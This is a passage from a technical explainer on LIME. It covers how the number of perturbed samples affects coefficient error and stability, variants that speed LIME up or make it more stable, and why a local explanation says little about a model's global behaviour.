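The time LIME takes grows with N, the number of perturbed samples, so using fewer samples saves time. But LIME draws its samples at random, so its coefficients are estimates that vary slightly between runs on the same input, and they vary more when N is smaller.

### Why N cannot simply be cut

For an image explanation with equal weights and many more samples than superpixels, the typical random error of a coefficient is about

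standard error ≈ 2s / √N

where s is the typical gap between the model's output and the surrogate's. In the earlier example with three superpixels, this gap is 0.05 for every mask. If LIME drew 1,000 masks at random instead of using each of the eight once, each coefficient would be off by about 0.003. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many calls, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

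In *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, Chaves compared the LIME package with a reimplementation on a photograph of a lion. Both used the default settings and 1,000 samples, so this amounts to running LIME twice with different random masks.

| Rank | LIME package | Reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0746 | 0.0688 |
| 2 | 0.0667 | 0.0600 |
| 3 | 0.0532 | 0.0570 |
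| 4 | 0.0351 | 0.0287 |
| 5 | 0.0241 | 0.0222 |
| 6 | 0.0179 | 0.0198 |
| 7 | 0.0149 | 0.0187 (another superpixel) |

The first six superpixels are the same and in the same order. We can estimate from the differences between the six pairs that a coefficient from a single run is off by about 0.0034. This error hardly matters at the top of the list, but the package's sixth and seventh coefficients are only 0.003 apart. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 calls. On Chaves's laptop, 1,000 calls took around 3 minutes, so 10,000 would take about half an hour.

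The same error matters more when there are more superpixels, because the coefficients are smaller on average. They add up to roughly the change in output between an image with everything hidden and the full image. If that change is 1, the average coefficient is 0.02 with 50 superpixels and 0.005 with 200. If s stays the same, each coefficient has the same error for a given number of calls, so keeping the error equally small relative to the coefficients takes 16 times as many calls with 200 superpixels as with 50.

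A narrower kernel also leaves less information per coefficient, because it concentrates the weight on fewer samples. In an image with 72 superpixels, a typical sample hides about half of them and gets a weight of about 0.5 at the default width of 0.25. Most samples have similar weights, so 1,000 of them are equivalent to about 970 equally weighted ones (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the untouched original). At a width of 0.1, 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 420, and matching the error from 1,000 calls at the default width would take about 2,300 calls.

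### What Garreau and Mardaoui proved

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients of image LIME settle down as N grows. For a fixed segmentation, they approach a limit that depends only on the model, the image and LIME's settings, not on the random draws. The proof leaves out the ridge penalty. For a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, it is enough to have

N ≥ 2²¹ · d⁷ · e^(4/σ²) · ln(8d/η) / ε²

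Here d is the number of superpixels, σ is the kernel width as the package defines it, ε is the error the user will tolerate, and η is the accepted chance of exceeding it. The error is the Euclidean distance between the coefficient vector and its limit, so it combines the errors of all the superpixels.

The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time, starting from 72 superpixels, a kernel width of 0.25 and a 5% chance of failure.

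| Change | N in the bound grows by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Half the error | 4 |
| Twice as many superpixels | about 137 |
| Chance of failure 0.1% instead of 5% | 1.4 |
| Kernel width 0.2 instead of 0.25 | about 4 × 10¹⁵ |

The required number of samples rises slowly with the confidence level, but steeply as superpixels are added or the kernel narrows. The formula is useless for choosing N, however. With an error of 0.1 and the same starting values, it gives about 10⁵⁰ samples, although 72 superpixels allow only 4.7 × 10²¹ different masks. The figure is so large because the proof combines several worst-case inequalities, whose effects multiply. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that they control the error poorly when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow. Their bound for images is slightly better than the corresponding ones for text and tables, but they attribute this to the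 proof and do not recommend using fewer samples for images. In their experiments on handwritten digits, five runs with 1,000 samples each gave coefficients close to the predicted limits.

They also derived a formula for the limit. For superpixel j it has the form

βⱼ = a · E[πf] + b · E[πzⱼf] + c · Σ E[πzₖf]

E stands for the average over all possible masks, π is a sample's weight, f is the model's output on that sample, and the sum runs over every other superpixel k. The constants a, b and c depend only on d and the kernel width. As the kernel widens, π approaches 1 and the constants approach −2, 4 and 0, so the formula reduces to the rule used for the three-superpixel example.

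Every term is linear in f, so the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. For example, if a classifier averages the outputs of five networks, its limiting explanation is the average of the networks' limiting explanations.

A stable explanation can still be a poor one. One of their simple models, a shape detector for greyscale images, illustrates this. It outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. LIME replaces hidden superpixels with black. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, as they should. If the shape extends over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1). With five superpixels that is 0.06, although hiding any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of this coefficient more precise but does not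 bring it closer to 1. Even a superpixel that contains only a tiny corner of the shape counts towards p.

The other is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed number and adds up the results. Hiding a superpixel then always changes the output by the same amount, whatever else is visible. The coefficient is

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ · (xᵤ − x̄ᵤ)

where the sum runs over the pixels u in superpixel j, λᵤ is the model's multiplier for the pixel, xᵤ is its original value and x̄ᵤ is the value LIME paints over it. If the two values are equal, the coefficient is zero however large the multipliers are. This is one reason standard LIME can miss a sticking plaster of nearly uniform colour, and more samples cannot fix it.

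### How much explanations vary in practice

Lindl and colleagues measured the stability of LIME in the same 2026 study that timed it. They explained each of 100 ImageNet photographs 10 times, keeping the superpixels fixed and drawing new masks each time. For each image, they took the 10 superpixels with the largest average coefficients, ignoring the sign, and used Kendall's W to compare how the 10 runs ranked them. W is 0 if the rankings don't agree at all and 1 if they are identical. LIME's mean W was 0.889, with a standard deviation of 0.080 across images. This mean corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between two runs.

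With 1,000 samples, the ranking of superpixels is fairly stable for a typical photograph, though not identical from run to run. W compares only their order, so the sizes of the coefficients may vary more. The test also doesn't cover the effect of a new segmentation, which could change the explanation.

Filling the hidden areas with generated content made the rankings less stable. The mean was 0.852 with LaMa and 0.723 with DeepFill. Lindl and colleagues suggest this is because standard LIME always gives a hidden superpixel the same average colour, whereas an inpainting network fills it differently depending on what else is hidden. Even so, explanations made with LaMa had slightly better quality scores than standard LIME's.

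Agarwal and Nguyen's earlier study, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), suggested the opposite about DeepFill. It shows photographs for which LIME's heatmaps change more from one random seed to the next than the DeepFill version's do, as well as cases where the DeepFill version did worse. Because they picked the favorable photographs from the 100 on which their version had the largest advantage, the 2026 averages are better evidence for a typical image.

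Stability also varies between inputs. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts. The classifier sorted posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. LIME repeatedly chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" for one post, but chose mostly uninformative words for another.

They found the most stable results for a random forest trained to imitate COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five columns, including race and age.

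Their least encouraging results came from artificial data with eight columns, where they knew which three mattered in each region. The columns LIME selected varied between runs, and it often selected columns that separated the regions instead of those that mattered within them. For one point, LIME selected the right columns when they drew samples ten times closer to it. More samples at the original distance would probably not have helped, because they would have come from the same mixture of regions.

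*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of LIME. It notes that with few samples or a small neighbourhood, a variable can appear to raise the prediction in one run and lower it in the next.

### Faster calls and fewer superpixels

Researchers have changed almost every step of LIME to make it faster or more stable, and Knab and colleagues sort the variants partly by the step they change. The simplest remedy is to run the model calls faster without changing the algorithm. Suppose a GPU needs 5 milliseconds to start each batch and 1 millisecond per image. With the default batches of 10, 1,000 samples take 1.5 seconds. With batches of 100 they take 1.05 seconds, and larger batches save almost no more time. The explanation is the same apart from rounding. This approach needs more memory and hardware, and it still makes 1,000 calls, so it saves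 no money for anyone who pays per call.

Using fewer, larger superpixels allows a smaller N. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) explained a photograph that a network classified as a hyena with 99.46% probability, using 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels while keeping N at 1,000. With 50 superpixels, the explanation highlighted particular parts of the image. As the number of superpixels rose, the coefficients shrank and became more alike, until no region stood out.

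Much of this is because LIME flips a coin to decide whether each superpixel stays visible. With 50 superpixels, about 10% of samples leave at least 60% of them visible, compared with only about 0.3% with 200 superpixels. If the network cannot recognise a hyena when half of it is missing, its hyena score is close to zero for nearly all samples, which leaves the surrogate almost no variation to fit.

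Larger superpixels avoid this but make the explanation coarser. The user has to decide how much detail to give up, since LIME has no rule for it.

### Letting the data decide N

A fixed N wastes calls on easy inputs and is too small for difficult ones. In the lion photograph, a few hundred calls would probably be enough to identify the top three superpixels, but determining which superpixel ranks sixth would take thousands.

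S-LIME (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) chooses N during the run. It uses a hypothesis test to estimate whether a fresh set of samples would lead to the same choice of components. If the result is too uncertain, it draws more samples and tests again. The test relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many random samples vary in a predictable way. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2025) write in *MindfulLIME* that S-LIME gives more stable explanations than standard LIME but does not guarantee identical ones, and that its running time needs more thorough study. A rule like this can also increase the number of calls. If two components have equal effects, no number of samples will establish which one ranks higher, so the user has to set a maximum.

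BayesLIME, also from 2021, replaces the ordinary regression with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. After a small first batch, it can estimate how many more samples would narrow the range to the width the user wants. If 200 calls give a range of ±0.02 and the user wants ±0.01, the total should be about 800 calls. The range mainly reflects the limited number of samples, so it can be narrow around a misleading value. In the three-superpixel example, the range for the second superpixel would narrow around 0.1, which is half that superpixel's effect in the full image.

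OptiLIME adjusts the kernel width instead of N. It searches for a width that makes the explanation as stable as possible while the surrogate still fits the model to a level the user sets. Stadler and colleagues note that this takes several runs of LIME for each explanation, so the added stability requires more model calls.

### Choosing better samples

Rashid and colleagues kept N at 1,000 and changed which images LIME generates. For each sample, their method picks a random number q between 0 and 1, then keeps each superpixel with probability q, so nearly complete and nearly empty images become as common as half-hidden ones. The 2016 paper described a similar method, but the package later switched to a coin flip for each superpixel.

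The method needs no extra model calls. In a test on 150 ImageNet photographs, with four segmentations of each and 10 runs per segmentation, it produced a wider range of model outputs than coin flips did, and the surrogate fitted them better on average. For the hyena, the explanation highlighted the same area with 50 superpixels as with 200. Where coin flips had already produced varied outputs, the two methods gave similar explanations.

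The improvement may be smaller than it appears. To avoid changing what LIME estimates, Rashid and colleagues also apply a correction that reduces an image's weight if coin flips would rarely leave that many superpixels visible. With 50 superpixels, this correction gives an image with 40 visible about 12,000 times less weight than one with 25 visible. The nearly complete images that the method adds therefore have little influence on the fit, and with enough samples both methods should arrive at the same explanation. Rashid and colleagues also judge the explanations partly by how much the coefficients differ from one another, but random error increases these differences too. The hyena result is stronger evidence, because random error would not keep highlighting the same place.

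GLIME, a 2023 variant of LIME, avoids wasting model calls on samples that barely affect the fit. With a narrow kernel, standard LIME draws samples and then gives most of them very low weights. GLIME draws samples close to the input more often and weights them all equally. As the number of samples grows, both methods converge to the same explanation, apart from the effect of the ridge penalty.

Drawing samples in proportion to their weights reduces the number needed by an amount that depends on the width. In an image with 72 superpixels and the default width of 0.25, the weights are so similar that the reduction is only about 3%. At a width of 0.05, a typical sample in standard LIME has a weight of about 0.00000004, and the unaltered image outweighs the other 999 samples combined. The ridge penalty then pushes all the coefficients almost to zero. With this sampling method, LIME would typically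 hide about 25 superpixels instead of 36, and all the samples would contribute.

Stadler and colleagues address the same waste for tabular data with optimal design of experiments, a branch of statistics. They choose the inputs that minimize the joint uncertainty of all the coefficients, a criterion called D-optimality. A sample far from the explained row has almost no weight, and one very close to it provides little information about the slope, so the best samples lie in between. With a single column, the optimal design places half the samples one kernel width above the row's value and half one kernel width below.

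They report that this significantly reduces the number of calls. The reduction should be largest for narrow kernels. At the package's default width, samples drawn around a row with 20 columns typically have a weight of about 0.4, so few are wasted. At a width of 1, the typical weight falls to about 0.00005.

The method also gives little warning when a linear surrogate is wrong, because its design assumes one. Two points determine a line, but they cannot show whether the model curves between them. So far the method covers only tabular data, models that predict a number rather than a class, and linear surrogates.

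Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar developed MindfulLIME, which removes the randomness from image LIME. It represents the superpixels as a graph, a network of linked points, and uses the graph to switch superpixels off in a systematic order. It keeps or discards each altered image based on the classifier's confidence in it. They report that, on chest X-rays, MindfulLIME used fewer samples than LIME, gave the same explanation every time under identical conditions, and highlighted areas closer to the regions marked in the dataset than LIME did.

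Standard LIME is also perfectly repeatable if the user fixes the random seed, so MindfulLIME's repeatability is weak evidence that its samples are well chosen. LIME's explanation could still depend heavily on the seed, and MindfulLIME's could similarly depend on its rule for choosing images. The closer match to the marked regions is better evidence, although a classifier may also rely on other parts of an X-ray. MindfulLIME may reduce calls by less than it reduces samples, because it has to run the classifier on an image before it can discard that image based on its confidence score.

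DLIME, an earlier method without randomness, uses rows from the training data instead of generating new ones. It groups them into clusters and fits the surrogate to the cluster nearest the row being explained. This gives repeatable explanations but requires the training data, and Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar doubt that it would work well for images or tables with many columns.

### Trained explainers and gradients

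A second network can learn to produce explanations directly. For each input, it outputs a coefficient for each component. Training adjusts the network over many inputs so that these coefficients predict the explained model's outputs on masked copies of each input. Explaining a new input then takes one run of the second network and no calls to the explained model.

Training a network to produce explanations saves calls only when there are many inputs to explain. If training uses 10 masked copies of each of 100,000 images, it takes a million calls, enough for 1,000 ordinary LIME explanations. Rezaee and colleagues' network for language-model prompts needed far fewer calls, but its explanations were slightly worse than LIME's. Any such network also has to be retrained when the model it explains changes, and it may do badly on inputs unlike its training data.

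Gradient methods need fewer model calls to explain a single image, because a neural network can compute its gradient for all pixels at once. Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's coefficients resemble the results of one such method, integrated gradients.

The link comes from their formula for linear models. If a network behaved like a linear model between the original image and the version with every superpixel painted over, LIME's coefficients would follow from the multipliers λᵤ. A network has no fixed multipliers, but its gradients can stand in for them. A single gradient at the original image is unreliable, because the output of a very confident network hardly reacts to small changes, even in pixels that matter. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore blend the painted-over image into the original in 20 steps and average the gradients along the way. The coefficient of superpixel j is then approximately

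βⱼ ≈ Σ gᵤ · (xᵤ − x̄ᵤ)

where gᵤ is the average gradient for pixel u. Each term is the integrated gradient of one pixel, and adding them up over a superpixel gives an estimate of its LIME coefficient.

The comparison of the two methods used 1,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. For each image, the overlap between the methods was the number of superpixels in both top-five lists divided by the number in at least one.

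| Network | Images | Layers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| VGG-style network | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means that between two and three of the five superpixels are the same, while random choices from 60 superpixels would give an overlap of 0.05. The two methods agree more than chance would produce, but the agreement is weaker in larger networks, where users would most like a shortcut. Some of the disagreement may come from LIME's sampling error, which the comparison does not isolate. Garreau and Mardaoui did not test which method gives better explanations, so either could be right where they disagree.

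The gradient-based method computes 20 gradients instead of making LIME's 1,000 model calls. Each gradient needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, roughly three times the computation of an ordinary call, so the total computation is about a seventeenth of LIME's. The method works only when the model's output changes smoothly with the input. A random forest's output stays constant until an input value crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and every coefficient would be zero.

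### Which remedies work with any model

Integrated gradients lack LIME's main advantage, which is that the user doesn't need access to the network's internals. Storing patch encodings, which made LIME fast on tissue slides, also requires that access.

The other remedies need only the model's outputs, except that DLIME also needs the model's training data and larger batches require control over how the model runs. Some remedies work only with certain types of data. Users can enlarge the superpixels, let S-LIME or BayesLIME choose N, or change how LIME draws its samples, as Rashid and colleagues, GLIME, Green LIME and MindfulLIME do. They can also train an explainer on outputs alone, if they can make the model calls that training requires.

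## What a local explanation says about the rest of the model

More model calls make LIME's coefficients more precise, but even with no sampling error, they would describe the model only on altered copies of one input. Many questions people ask about a model concern other inputs, such as whether it ever uses an applicant's postcode, or whether a higher income always raises a credit score.

### Local and global fidelity

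Fidelity is how closely a surrogate g reproduces the outputs of the model f. Local and global fidelity use the same measure of error:

error(P) = average over inputs z from P of (f(z) − g(z))²

Local and global fidelity differ only in P, the set of inputs that goes into the average. For local fidelity, P is the neighbourhood of the explained input, with closer inputs weighted more heavily, and for global fidelity it is the whole population of inputs. The LIME package calculates R² from the weighted perturbed samples, so R² is a local measure.

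Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the local fidelity of a LIME explanation does not imply global fidelity, since a feature that matters near one input may not matter overall, and vice versa. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but that global explanations that are both faithful and readable remain hard to find for complex models.

Global fidelity implies local fidelity if the surrogate matches the model everywhere, but not necessarily if fidelity is measured as an average. If a neighbourhood holds 1% of the population, the mean squared error there can be up to 100 times the global value. A surrogate with a global mean squared error of 0.001 is typically off by about 0.03, but in that neighbourhood it could be off by about 0.3.

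Readable global surrogates are hard to find because a surrogate's complexity, fidelity and coverage (the size of the region it describes) trade off against each other, as Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. In one of their two-dimensional examples, a decision tree with seven leaves agreed with the model on 92% of a grid of points. A larger tree could agree more often but would be harder to read. A simple surrogate can fit well if it covers a smaller region, but they point out that an accurate surrogate for a very small region would probably not be very useful.

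### Why one explanation leaves the rest open

The argument that a local explanation cannot settle questions about the whole model goes as follows:

1. LIME fits its surrogate to the model's outputs on the perturbed samples, and samples with almost no weight have almost no effect on the fit.
2. Two models can agree on all the samples that carry weight and disagree on other inputs.
3. LIME then gives both models practically the same explanation.
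4. If a question about overall behaviour has a different answer for each model, the explanation cannot show which answer is right.

When LIME explains a photograph of a cat, it runs the classifier only on copies of that photograph with patches painted over. A second classifier could give the same outputs as the first on all of those copies but label every other photograph "toaster". LIME would produce the same explanation for both classifiers if it used the same random masks.

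For text, LIME creates samples only by deleting words from the original, so no sample contains a new word. If a loan application never mentions bankruptcy, LIME's explanation doesn't show how the model treats the word "bankruptcy".

One explanation can still disprove a general claim about the model. If LIME gives an applicant's postcode a large coefficient, and changing only the postcode changes the model's score, then the model does not ignore postcodes. But a coefficient of zero for one applicant does not show that the model ignores postcodes for everyone. In the newsgroup example, the explanation showed that the classifier relied on "Posting" for one message. Ribeiro and colleagues needed the word counts from the training data to see how widespread the problem was.

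### A feature that decides the sign

A small example shows how much a perfectly accurate local explanation can leave out. Suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, with values spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1, and returns

f = x1 if x2 is positive, and −x1 otherwise.

The table shows the linear surrogate for four inputs, fitted to samples within 0.1 of each value.

| Input (x1, x2) | Output | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
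|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.8) | 0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| (−0.3, 0.6) | −0.3 | +1 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.8) | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | +7.5 |

In the first three rows, the surrogate matches the model exactly throughout the neighbourhood, so R² is 1. But x2 has a coefficient of zero, even though it determines whether x1 raises or lowers the output. The coefficient of x1 has opposite signs in the first and third explanations, and neither explanation shows that x2 is the reason. The role of x2 is visible only in neighbourhoods that cross x2 = 0, and 90% of inputs are too far from x2 = 0 for their neighbourhoods to cross it.

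The surrogate from the first row, g = x1, describes the whole model poorly. Its mean squared error over the population is 2/3, twice the error of predicting zero for every input. No linear surrogate does better than predicting zero, because the positive and negative effects of x1 cancel out.

For a linear model, a local explanation is also the global one. If f = 2·x1 − x2, the surrogate has coefficients of 2 and −1 around every input, with zero error. But a model that is linear only near the explained input would produce the same explanation, so the user needs another source to know that the model is linear throughout.

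### Whether real models behave this way

One objection is that a trained model's behaviour near one input may be a reasonable guide to its behaviour elsewhere, because trained models are not arbitrary functions. A classifier that learned from photographs, for example, will not label every image except one cat as a toaster.

How far a local explanation holds depends on how quickly the model's slope can change. Suppose the slope for some feature is 1 at the explained input and cannot change by more than 0.5 per unit of distance. The slope must then be positive at every input less than 2 units away. This conclusion about other inputs depends on the limit of 0.5, which LIME does not estimate. A random forest has no such limit because its output changes in jumps.

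A feature's effect on a model's prediction can also change direction in simple data. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, a standard test problem with two features. They explained one prediction using samples from circles of different sizes around the same point. The first feature's coefficient was positive with the largest circle but negative with smaller ones, where the surrogate matched the network's predictions more often.

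Random error does not explain the change of sign, because when they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, the average coefficient of one feature also crossed zero as the circle grew. They suggest showing users explanations for a range of radii instead of one. This would warn users that the model's behaviour changes with distance from the input, but it would still only describe the model around that one input.

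### How wide LIME's neighbourhood is

Another objection is that users can widen the kernel so that the explanation covers more of the model. For tables, LIME's default neighbourhood is already very wide, because LIME redraws numerical values from all four quartile ranges wherever the explained row lies. The documentation of the *lime package* describes an option to draw values around the explained row instead of around each column's mean in the training data, but in the source code this option only has an effect if the user also turns off the quartile ranges.

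The kernel does little to correct this. At the default width of 0.75·√d for a table with d columns, a sample in which k columns have moved to a different range gets

weight = exp(−k / (1.125·d))

A typical sample has moved in three quarters of its columns and gets a weight of 0.51. A sample that has moved in every column still gets 0.41, whether the table has 2 columns or 200, so LIME doesn't come close to ignoring even the most distant samples.

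Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the coefficients approach when the kernel is very wide and the number of samples is large. With four ranges per column, the coefficient of column j becomes

βⱼ = 4/3 · (average output when column j is in the explained row's range − average output overall)

This is an average over the whole range of the data. The explained row affects it only through the interval that contains the row's value for column j.

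The next table shows how much the settings affect the coefficients for the sign-switching model at the input (0.75, 0.75), where the model's output is 0.75. The last three rows use quartile ranges and leave out sampling error and the ridge penalty.

| Setting | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual values, samples within 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ranges, extremely narrow kernel | 1 | 1 |
| Ranges, default kernel | 0.12 | 0.12 |
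| Ranges, all samples weighted equally | 0 | 0 |

With ranges and a narrow kernel, x2 gets a large coefficient after all, because LIME redraws x2 from another range, often making it negative, rather than moving it slightly. A table row counts as close if most of its columns stay in the same range, even if the remaining column changes a lot.

With the default kernel, both coefficients are small, and the surrogate predicts 0.17 for the explained input instead of 0.75. The explanation doesn't describe the model accurately near that input, and it isn't useful as a global description either. R² is about 0.02, so a user who checked it would see that the fit is poor.

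The range a value falls in also affects the explanation of a linear model. Garreau and von Luxburg show that each coefficient is then proportional to the model's multiplier for that feature, but the factor depends on the range containing the explained row's value. If f = 2·x1 − x2 and the data are spread as before, x1 gets a coefficient of 2 when its value is in the top range, then 0.67, −0.67 and −2 in the ranges below. The sign changes even though the model's slope is the same everywhere, because the coefficient compares one range with the other three.

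A wide kernel does not give global fidelity either, because LIME draws each column's values separately. If age and years of employment always rise together and each is split into four ranges, only 4 of the 16 combinations occur in the data. Three quarters of the samples have combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The surrogate has to fit the model's outputs on these samples too.

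Averaging over a wide region also hides rare behaviour. Suppose a model with 20 columns rejects every applicant whose values in five particular columns fall in particular ranges, and the explained row is outside all five ranges. If the columns are independent, about 1 applicant in 1,000 meets this rule, as do about 5 of LIME's 5,000 samples. Even if the rule changes the output from 0 to 1, it shifts each of the five columns' coefficients by only about 0.001 when all samples count equally. If the surrogate is typically off by 0.1, each coefficient has a random error of about 0.003, so the rule would go unnoticed.

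Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested whether LIME's explanations of table rows are local. They distinguish features that influence predictions across the whole dataset from those that matter only in a small area. In a decision tree, for example, features near the root affect more predictions than those near the leaves. They argue that global influences tend to obscure local ones in LIME's explanations.

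They measured local fidelity as

LocalFid(x, g) = accuracy of g against f on inputs drawn evenly from a ball around x

The radius of the ball is a percentage of the distance from x to the furthest point in the dataset. On the interlocking crescents, LIME explained three predictions of a random forest. Its linear boundaries all had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three points. The surrogates were also less accurate in small balls than in large ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a local explanation.

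They repeated the test on four public datasets, using forests of 200 trees and a radius of 5%. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, reduced width | Samples near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
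| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Reducing the width made little difference, even though Laugel and colleagues chose the best width for each dataset. The last column shows their own method, which finds the nearest point where the forest's predicted class changes and samples around it. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the score depends on separating the two classes, while LIME fits the predicted probabilities. It is still good evidence that LIME's default explanations can describe the immediate neighbourhood poorly. Knab and colleagues call this the "locality issue" and list it among LIME's known problems.

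Narrowing the kernel can also distort the explanation. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg studied a version of LIME for tables that measures distances between the actual values. If the kernel is too narrow, almost all the samples with non-negligible weight have the same mask as the explained row, so the surrogate can only fit a constant. Some moderate widths also distort the coefficients. For the model 10·x1 − 10·x2, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished. *s-LIME* (2022) also shows that LIME's weights can produce an estimate far from the model's gradient.

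LIME explains a photograph using only altered copies of it, but the alterations are large, with half of the superpixels painted over in a typical sample. The link Garreau and Mardaoui found between LIME and integrated gradients also suggests that the explanation covers a wide range of changes to the image, since those gradients come from the whole path between the painted-over image and the original.

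Users can easily overlook all this, because the explanation the package returns does not include the kernel width. It lists the coefficients, the intercept, R² and the surrogate's prediction for the explained input. Someone given only a chart of coefficients cannot tell how large a neighbourhood they describe.

### Checking explanations from outside

People who receive explanations often cannot run the model themselves. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider a company that screens job applications and gives every applicant a decision and an explanation. The company controls both, so it could make up explanations that look fair. The paper examines whether applicants could detect this by pooling their decisions and explanations.

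In their framework, each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that should match the model there. The local loss is the share of the population inside the region on which the classifier and the model disagree. The auditor wants to know how many explanations have a local loss above some threshold, but sees only a random sample of inputs with their decisions and explanations.

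To check an explanation, the auditor needs data from other people who fall inside its region, so the amount of data needed depends on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region holds one applicant in a million and 10,000 applicants pool their data, the chance that at least one other applicant falls inside it is about 1%.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With much less data, any auditing method will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations. Their proof uses the same idea as the argument about models that agree near one input. They construct models that differ in how well the explanations fit, but whose decisions look the same to an auditor with too few points per region. They also give a method that succeeds with data proportional to 1/λ, so small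 regions are the main obstacle.

Making the regions larger is not always possible. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the model assigns the inner and outer spheres to one class and the middle sphere to the other. If a linear classifier is wrong for less than a sixth of the data in a ball around a point on the outer sphere, that ball holds at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one point in a billion. The spheres are spaced to make linear explanations difficult, so real data may be easier to explain.

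The theorems do not apply directly to LIME. They assume a model that outputs one of two classes and explanations with a specified region, whereas LIME usually fits probabilities and uses weights that decrease with distance. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that LIME can be read as giving explanations of this form, but that requires setting a cut-off for the weights and turning the surrogate into a classifier. The lower bound also shows only that hard cases exist. The explanations in its proof are boxes with a constant prediction, as in Anchors, a later method from the researchers who developed LIME.

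Unlike the applicants, a person who runs LIME can call the model on as many new inputs inside the region as they like. People who only receive the results still face the same obstacle as the applicants. For tables with LIME's default kernel, the region would have to be very large, so there would be plenty of data to check the surrogate against, but the surrogate might fit badly. For images, other people's photographs don't help, because the neighbourhood consists of painted-over copies of a single photograph.

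### When global questions are easier

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that whether a question is harder to answer for a whole model than for one input depends on the model and the question. The paper studies "sufficient reasons". A set of features is a sufficient reason for one prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that does this for every input.

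Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two yes/no features is 1. When both are 1, either feature alone is a sufficient reason for the output. Neither alone is sufficient for every input, so the only global sufficient reason contains both.

The table shows how hard it is to determine whether a sufficient reason of at most a given size exists.

| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
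| Linear classifier | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the running time grows manageably with the size of the model. For the NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are even harder.

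The global question is easier for trees and neural networks because only one minimal set of features answers it. If two sets of features are each sufficient for every input, the features they share are also sufficient. So an algorithm can try to remove features one at a time, in any order, and always find the same smallest set. For a single input there can be exponentially many minimal sets, and the order of removal determines which one the algorithm finds.

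For linear classifiers it is the other way round. When an algorithm explains one input, each feature's contribution is known, so it can pick the largest. To explain the model's behaviour on all inputs, it has to check whether any combination of values for the chosen features brings the total so close to the threshold that the other features could change the class, and k yes/no features have 2^k combinations. So someone who knows every weight of a linear model, which is a complete global description of it, may still be unable to answer some questions about its overall behaviour.

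These results do not apply directly to LIME. Bassan and colleagues assume full knowledge of the model's structure and, for their main results, yes/no features, while LIME has access only to the model's outputs. Without knowing the structure, proving that a set of features is sufficient for every input could require running the model on all possible inputs, which means about a billion runs for 30 yes/no features. LIME's coefficients also do not identify sufficient reasons. Holding the features with the largest coefficients fixed may not guarantee the prediction, and changing a feature with a coefficient of zero may change it.

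In a yes/no version of the sign-switching example, the output is 1 if x1 and x2 are equal and 0 otherwise. Every sufficient reason, even for a single input, has to include x2, because the output must stay the same whatever values the omitted features take. The linear surrogate with a narrow neighbourhood missed x2 because it was fitted only to small changes in the input. However, a sufficient reason is only a list of features, so it would show that x1 and x2 both matter, but not that x2 reverses the effect of x1.

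## Whether many local explanations add up to a global one

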